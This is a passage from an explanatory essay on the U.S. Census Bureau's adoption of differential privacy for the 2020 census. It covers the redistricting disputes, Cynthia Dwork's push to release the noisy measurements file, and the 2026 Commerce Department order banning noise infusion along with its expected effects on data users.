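The panel's other criticisms concern data that users received late or not at all. The main file of detailed tables came out in May 2023, whereas its 2010 counterpart came out in summer 2011. The 2020 file had 36 block-level tables, compared with 73 in the 2010 file. Tables linking people to their households, which local governments use to plan services, were the worst affected. The panel blamed the delays mainly on the Bureau's decision to adopt an untested method late in its planning, with no backup. This is a strong objection to how the Bureau introduced differential privacy,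 and a larger ε would not have resolved it.

### Redistricting and minority voters

Congressional districts within a state must have populations as nearly equal as practicable. Under the Voting Rights Act, courts also ask whether a minority group is large and compact enough to form a majority in a district. Mapmakers check both by adding up the counts for census blocks, which are the least accurate counts in the new data. Adding many blocks together largely cancels random errors but not a consistent bias.

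In 2021 Christopher Kenny and colleagues, a group of political scientists and statisticians, tested the demonstration data and concluded that the system would harm redistricting. Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues had reached a milder conclusion that year. Kenny's group dismissed their work as theoretical and based on an earlier version of the system, and said its own analysis showed what would happen "in practice".

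Critics replied that Kenny's group had compared the new data with published 2010 figures, which swapping had already altered. This objection is sound for race and ethnicity but not for total population, which swapping left unchanged in every block. The comparison was therefore a fair test of whether districts would have equal populations, but a less reliable test of how many minority voters they would contain.

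By 2023 Kenny and colleagues had a more favorable view. The National Academies panel quotes their finding that the TopDown algorithm and swapping were similarly accurate, with errors generally no larger than other errors in the census. The errors could still be relatively large in places with few people.

### Dwork's reply on privacy

Kenny's group had also argued in 2021 that the new system might not protect privacy. They predicted the race and ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina by combining the voters' surnames and addresses with census data on each block. The predictions were as accurate with the protected data as with the 2010 data.

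Dwork and nine other specialists answered in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). They cited her example that a study of smoking and cancer does not violate a smoker's privacy. The prediction about a voter likewise depends on general patterns linking names, places and ethnicity, and it changes if she moves across the country. They added that the result showed the protected data were still useful for this kind of research.

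This correctly answers the claim that the predictions revealed a flaw in differential privacy, but it will not satisfy voters who do not want others to guess their ethnicity.

Bun and colleagues also wrote that "no technology competing with differential privacy exists" for meeting the Bureau's obligations. The Bureau's tests of heavier swapping support this claim for an agency that must publish block-level tables. For its 2021 census, Britain's statistical office instead combined swapping with other methods, including small random changes to tables, and published nothing for areas of fewer than 100 people. Such a minimum would be much harder to adopt in the United States, where states draw their district maps from census blocks.

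### Alabama's lawsuit

In 2021, Alabama sued the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau. Some of the outside studies became expert evidence, and Abowd filed declarations describing the attack on the 2010 tables. A group of privacy experts submitted a brief arguing that differential privacy was the right response to reconstruction attacks, but did not defend how the Bureau had applied it.

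The district court ruled for the government on procedural grounds without deciding the technical dispute, and the case ended in September 2021. The same lawyers later brought *Fair Lines America Foundation v. Department of Commerce*, which was formally about records on group quarters, but differential privacy again became a central topic.

### Why the two sides talked past each other

According to danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy, better explanations of the algorithm could not have ended the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what census data are. Their account draws on 47 interviews and four years of fieldwork. Neither author was neutral, because boyd had argued for privacy at the 2019 workshop and Sarathy contributed to an open-source differential privacy project.

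The Bureau's scientists saw published figures as estimates that already contained errors from missed households, guesses about missing answers and 30 years of swapping. They thought users would welcome a method that made one of these errors measurable. But many users had never heard of swapping and had treated the published tables as the truth. These users felt deceived when the Bureau defended the new noise by pointing out flaws in the old data. There was a similar misunderstanding in 2018, when the Bureau asked which tables people needed. It wanted to know where accuracy mattered most, but users replied that they needed everything.

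This explains much of the anger, but some of the conflict was about real losses. Losing a table on children in rented homes, for example, was a problem for planners whatever their philosophy of statistics.

The Census Bureau removed negative and fractional numbers so that the published data would look like an ordinary count, hoping to avoid alarming users and courts. This post-processing introduced the bias that demographers complained about and hid the noisy counts that Dwork and other specialists needed to judge the system.

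## Dwork's answers: publish the noisy counts, and do not ban noise

In the summer of 2021, before Alabama's lawsuit ended, Dwork proposed addressing many of the demographers' complaints by having the Census Bureau publish the noisy measurements file, which holds the TopDown algorithm's counts before post-processing. The Bureau did so in 2023. Three years later the Commerce Department banned noise from federal statistics, and Dwork had to defend the use of noise itself.

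### The request for the noisy measurements file

Dwork, Greenwood and King (2021) wrote in the Boston Globe article *There’s a simple solution to the latest census fight* that Alabama and the government could both have much of what they wanted. Ruth Greenwood directs the Election Law Clinic at Harvard Law School, and Gary King is a Harvard political scientist who developed methods for detecting gerrymandering.

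Their case began with swapping. The Bureau had kept its details secret, so outsiders could not measure how it had distorted earlier counts. With differential privacy, the Bureau can publish the size and distribution of the noise without weakening the privacy guarantee. A statistician who knows these can correct for the noise and calculate a margin of error. This is difficult with the official 2020 tables because post-processing biased them, but the noisy counts have no such bias.

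They also answered complaints about absurd figures for single blocks. They argued that nobody needs census tables to learn the age, sex and race of the two people on Liberty Island, but that the figures do need to be accurate for whatever district those two people end up in.

On August 12 the three sent the Bureau's acting director a letter, *Request for release of “noisy measurements file” by September 30* (Dwork, King, Greenwood and colleagues, 2021). Its 59 signatories included both supporters and critics of the 2020 system. One was David Van Riper, who had argued, together with Ruggles, that chance explained most of the Bureau's reconstruction matches. Four others, including Kosuke Imai, belonged to Kenny's group, which had concluded that the new system would harm redistricting.

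Dwork and her cosigners saw no "legal, statistical, or privacy obstacle" to publishing the noisy counts. The Bureau had already used its privacy loss budget to produce them and had computed the official tables from them, so the same ε covers both. However, an ε of 17 offers limited reassurance, and an attacker could learn at least as much from the noisy counts as from tables computed from them.

### The lawsuit and the release

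The Bureau missed the deadline. On October 31, 2022, Justin Phillips, a political scientist at Columbia University, sued for the file under the Freedom of Information Act. Greenwood's clinic represented him. According to the American Redistricting Project, the Bureau announced in January 2023 that it would publish noisy measurements made from 2010 data. On March 27 it promised the 2020 file as well, and Phillips dropped his suit two weeks later.

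The Bureau released the noisy counts behind the 2020 redistricting data in June 2023 and those behind the more detailed tables on October 23 of that year (U.S. Census Bureau, *Census Bureau Releases 2020 Census DHC Noisy Measurement File*, 2023). It classed both as research products, not official counts. By then, states had drawn their new districts from the post-processed data, so the counts came too late for the use that Dwork and her cosigners had stressed most.

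### How much error post-processing adds

Dwork had gone further in her interview with Angwin, saying that "most of the error in TopDown" came from post-processing. She wished the Bureau would either abandon that step or publish the noisy counts too. She gave the example of flipping a fair coin 1,000 times and reporting 500 whenever there are fewer than 500 heads, which makes the average report too high. TopDown cuts off low results only at zero, so the comparison fits empty and nearly empty places better than a town of 500.

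Whether Dwork was right about the error depends on what a user wants to know. Suppose 100 blocks are empty and the Bureau adds Laplace noise to each block's count, with a typical error of 3 people.

| | Typical error for one block | Typical error for all 100 together |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy counts | 3 | 30 |
| Negative counts replaced with zero | 2.1 | 108 |

Removing the negative numbers brings each block's count closer to the truth, because half of the errors disappear. But the remaining errors are all positive, so they no longer cancel, and the 100 empty blocks appear to hold about 106 people in total. TopDown's separate measurements of larger areas limit this effect, but not for every district a mapmaker might draw.

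In 2023, Kenny and colleagues tested the noisy measurements from the 2010 data. They found the file too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial populations, and reported that post-processing greatly reduced the noise. The Bureau also says post-processing improves accuracy for smaller areas. Dwork's remark therefore describes the bias fairly, but as a statement about error in general it is wrong for many of the small counts people look up.

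The file was also hard to use. In *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users* (2023), Cory McCartan, Tyler Simko and Imai described how they had converted it into a workable format and urged the Bureau to publish future versions differently. Abowd replied in a commentary that the choice of official tables mattered more than the noisy file. He argued that if the Bureau designed the redistricting tables better, it could take fewer noisy measurements, avoid the post-processing bias and give a margin of error for every published figure. This would achieve what Dwork wanted without asking ordinary users to work with a research file.

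### The June 2026 order

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or DAO 216-26, took effect on June 4, 2026. It applies to statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates gross domestic product. Both must now protect confidentiality mainly by coarsening (rounding figures, grouping them or giving ranges). They may use suppression (withholding figures) as a last resort, but they may not use noise infusion for any statistical product.

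The order names no particular techniques. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that officials still allow probabilistic rounding, which might randomly turn a 7 into a 5 or a 10. Existing publications stay as they are, and researchers may use noise in papers that carry a disclaimer.

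The Bureau says users found noisy statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce Department spokesperson, said "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products. She did not respond when NPR asked for examples, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). At a statistics conference on August 2, Bureau officials also said noise is hard to explain to users. They called the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality a policy question, and said accuracy now had priority.

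The department is right that noise makes a published count less accurate than the confidential one, but so does rounding, and withholding a figure leaves users with no count at all. Rounding to the nearest 10 produces a typical error of about 2.9 people, almost the same as Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. An advantage of rounding is that users know the error never exceeds 5, but it has no equivalent of ε, so nobody can add up the privacy lost across many rounded tables.

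### The political case for the ban

Outside the government, the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, had campaigned against differential privacy. In an August 2025 explainer, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*, the center objected that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even with a citizenship question on the census. It also argued that counting noncitizens takes political power away from conservative areas.

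Some opponents object on principle. Chronicles' *How the 2020 United States Census Defrauded the American People* says: "The census is supposed to count people, not simulate them." It also says the government never falsified data in earlier censuses, which overlooks three decades of swapping. Differential privacy did not shift seats in Congress between states, because the Bureau left the state totals exact.

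On July 2, 2026, Dwork, Abowd and five other specialists published a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog blaming the order on "political interest, not scientific merit". They pointed out that Title 13 forbids what the center was asking for, whatever method the Bureau uses.

The center's explainer is good evidence of what the center wants but weaker evidence of why the department acted. Bureau officials said Vought's office had repeatedly raised concerns about noise, which suggests a connection, but they denied any political aim. Paul Francis, commenting below the post, found a sinister motive far-fetched. He thought officials wanted to avoid another "2020 DP debacle" and had overreacted by banning all noise.

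Dwork and her cosigners also wrote that the order bypassed legally required procedures, but they did not name them. Jarosz and colleagues note that internal orders of this kind do not require a public comment period. One of those colleagues, Jae June Lee, also signed Dwork's post. The complaint that the department consulted too few experts does not depend on the legal claim. Brookings' *What's the noise?* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren also questioned the technical evidence and the consultation.

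### The brewery example

The main technical argument in the post extends an example by the economist Nathan Goldschlag. If a county has one brewery, publishing the number of brewery employees reveals how many people that brewery employs. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own employees from the total and learn how many the other has. If the Bureau withholds the number, someone thinking of opening a brewery knows less about the market.

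Dwork and her coauthors add a case in which the Bureau coarsens every figure and still exposes everyone. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. The Bureau publishes only totals that combine two firms, such as these:

| Total | Firms included | Employees |
|---|---|---|
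| A | Both firms in North Bend | 17 |
| B | Both firms in South Bend | 28 |
| C | Both breweries | 32 |
| E | Both publicly owned firms | 20 |

Adding C and E counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting B removes the South Bend firms, so the North Bend brewery has (32 + 20 − 28)/2 = 12 employees. The North Bend bottler then has 17 − 12 = 5, the South Bend brewery 32 − 12 = 20 and the South Bend bottler 20 − 12 = 8. (The post also includes a total D for the two bottlers, but it adds nothing because A + B = C + D.)

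The example proves that tables that look safe separately can be unsafe together. The post goes too far in adding that "it can't be fixed", because an agency can check its tables jointly before publishing them. If it withholds E, an outsider can work out only that the North Bend brewery has between 5 and 16 employees, assuming that every firm has at least one. The brewery's owner, however, knows the number is 12 and can still work out the other three firms' numbers from A, B and C. To protect the firms from one another, the agency would have to withhold more, and might end up publishing only the county total of 45.

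Lars Vilhuber, an economist, helped create the Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators. While designing them, his team simulated using suppression instead of noise. He told Talking Points Memo that only about 10 percent of the data would have remained.

Noise is not an easy solution for the brewery totals either. One person changes a population count by 1, but a firm can change an employment total by its entire staff. The Bureau would need Laplace noise with a typical error of 28 to hide, at ε = 1, whether a firm of up to 20 people is in the data. That error is almost as large as the total for both breweries. The Bureau has used other kinds of noise for business data, with weaker guarantees. The example is therefore a better argument against banning all noise than for using differential privacy on small groups of firms.

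### Dwork's reply to readers

Some readers of the post defended the ban or criticized the 2020 system. Simon Kissane doubted that the 17 Native Americans reported in Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic village in New York, lived there. He suggested that the Bureau never turn a true zero into a positive number. This would remove many strange results but break the differential privacy guarantee. If a published 17 were possible only when at least one Native American lived in the village, the figure would prove that someone did. The probability of that result would rise from zero to something positive when one person joined the data, and no finite ε allows that.

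Dwork responded that the 2020 method did not put people where nobody can live, because the Bureau added no noise to its count of the places where people can live. She attributed residents in the middle of a lake to mapping errors. Her answer covers blocks without housing, but not blocks where TopDown placed residents even though every home was vacant.

She also defended the reason for adopting differential privacy. The Bureau attacked its own 2010 tables using only about a thirtieth of the published statistics, and showed that an attacker could infer, with 95 percent accuracy, the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the most common group on their block. This is strong evidence against returning to the 2010 tables, though it does not determine how much noise the Bureau should add.

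### What the Bureau expects to lose

The Bureau acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce the detail it publishes, especially for small areas and groups. Its plans differ by product.

| Product | Plans announced by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2030 Census | New research plan; demonstration data in mid-2027 |
| American Community Survey | Gradual change, with the first five-year file free of noise for 2029 |
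| County Business Patterns | Alternatives to noise under study |
| Job and commuting statistics | Noise continues for now where agreements with 12 states require it |
| Main economic indicators | Little disruption, since most already rely on suppression |

Redistricting data may change the most. Officials said the Bureau last published them without noise infusion in 1980. The 1980 file had less detail on race, no voting-age population and block figures for only some areas. Abowd expects most mapmakers to find such coarse data unusable. The order would also rule out a noisy measurements file for 2030, the remedy Dwork obtained for the 2020 census.

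Accounts of the August 2 session conflict on whether the Census Bureau will drop entire products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), citing attendees' notes, reports that officials confirmed the loss of whole data sets. But Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that the Bureau is not discontinuing any products. Both accounts are consistent with the Bureau keeping a product's name while cutting many of its tables.

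The ban could also affect which questions the census includes. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked plans for the 2030 census include the order as a reason to drop questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. If those questions were dropped, the Bureau would not have that data to publish in any form.

### Critics of the 2020 system and the ban

Opposition to the 2020 system has not led to broad support for the order among data users. Beth Jarosz, vice president of the Association of Public Data Users, said that even people who disliked the Bureau's methods were "very concerned". *Big news on disclosure avoidance* (2026) reproduces a joint statement against the order by five organizations, including the Population Association of America, the demographers' professional society.

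IPUMS, the Minnesota data center Ruggles founded, signed a September letter from The Census Project (2026), a coalition of census users. The letter criticized the delay the order had caused and described noise infusion as a family of modern techniques that agencies had used for years. It asked the department to resolve the problems holding up the data, but did not ask it to withdraw the order. The signature therefore shows concern about the order's consequences, not a change of mind about differential privacy.

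The delay affected the American Community Survey, which provides yearly figures on income, housing and other subjects. On August 4 the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date for the 2025 estimates because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. The bureau's *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026) came out on October 29. Census State Data Centers (2026) circulated an analysis describing the estimates as the survey's first release under the new policy and raising the question of whether the change had affected the data.

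Dwork continued to campaign. She and Greenwood published another editorial in the Boston Globe that summer, and on October 1 they joined boyd and Sarathy for a public discussion at Harvard Law School. Hardy (2026), introducing the transcript in *Counted*, lists other changes to the 2030 Census under review at the White House budget office, including a citizenship question and the reclassification of noncitizens as nonresidents.

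Opponents of differential privacy also sued over the 2020 results. A federal court in Florida dismissed the case on July 7, partly because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and they filed notice of appeal to the Supreme Court the next day. The Commerce Department's order does not depend on that case, and the department had announced no change to the order by early December 2026. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 count, but the Bureau plans to publish its demonstration data in mid-2027, well before the next president takes office in January 2029.
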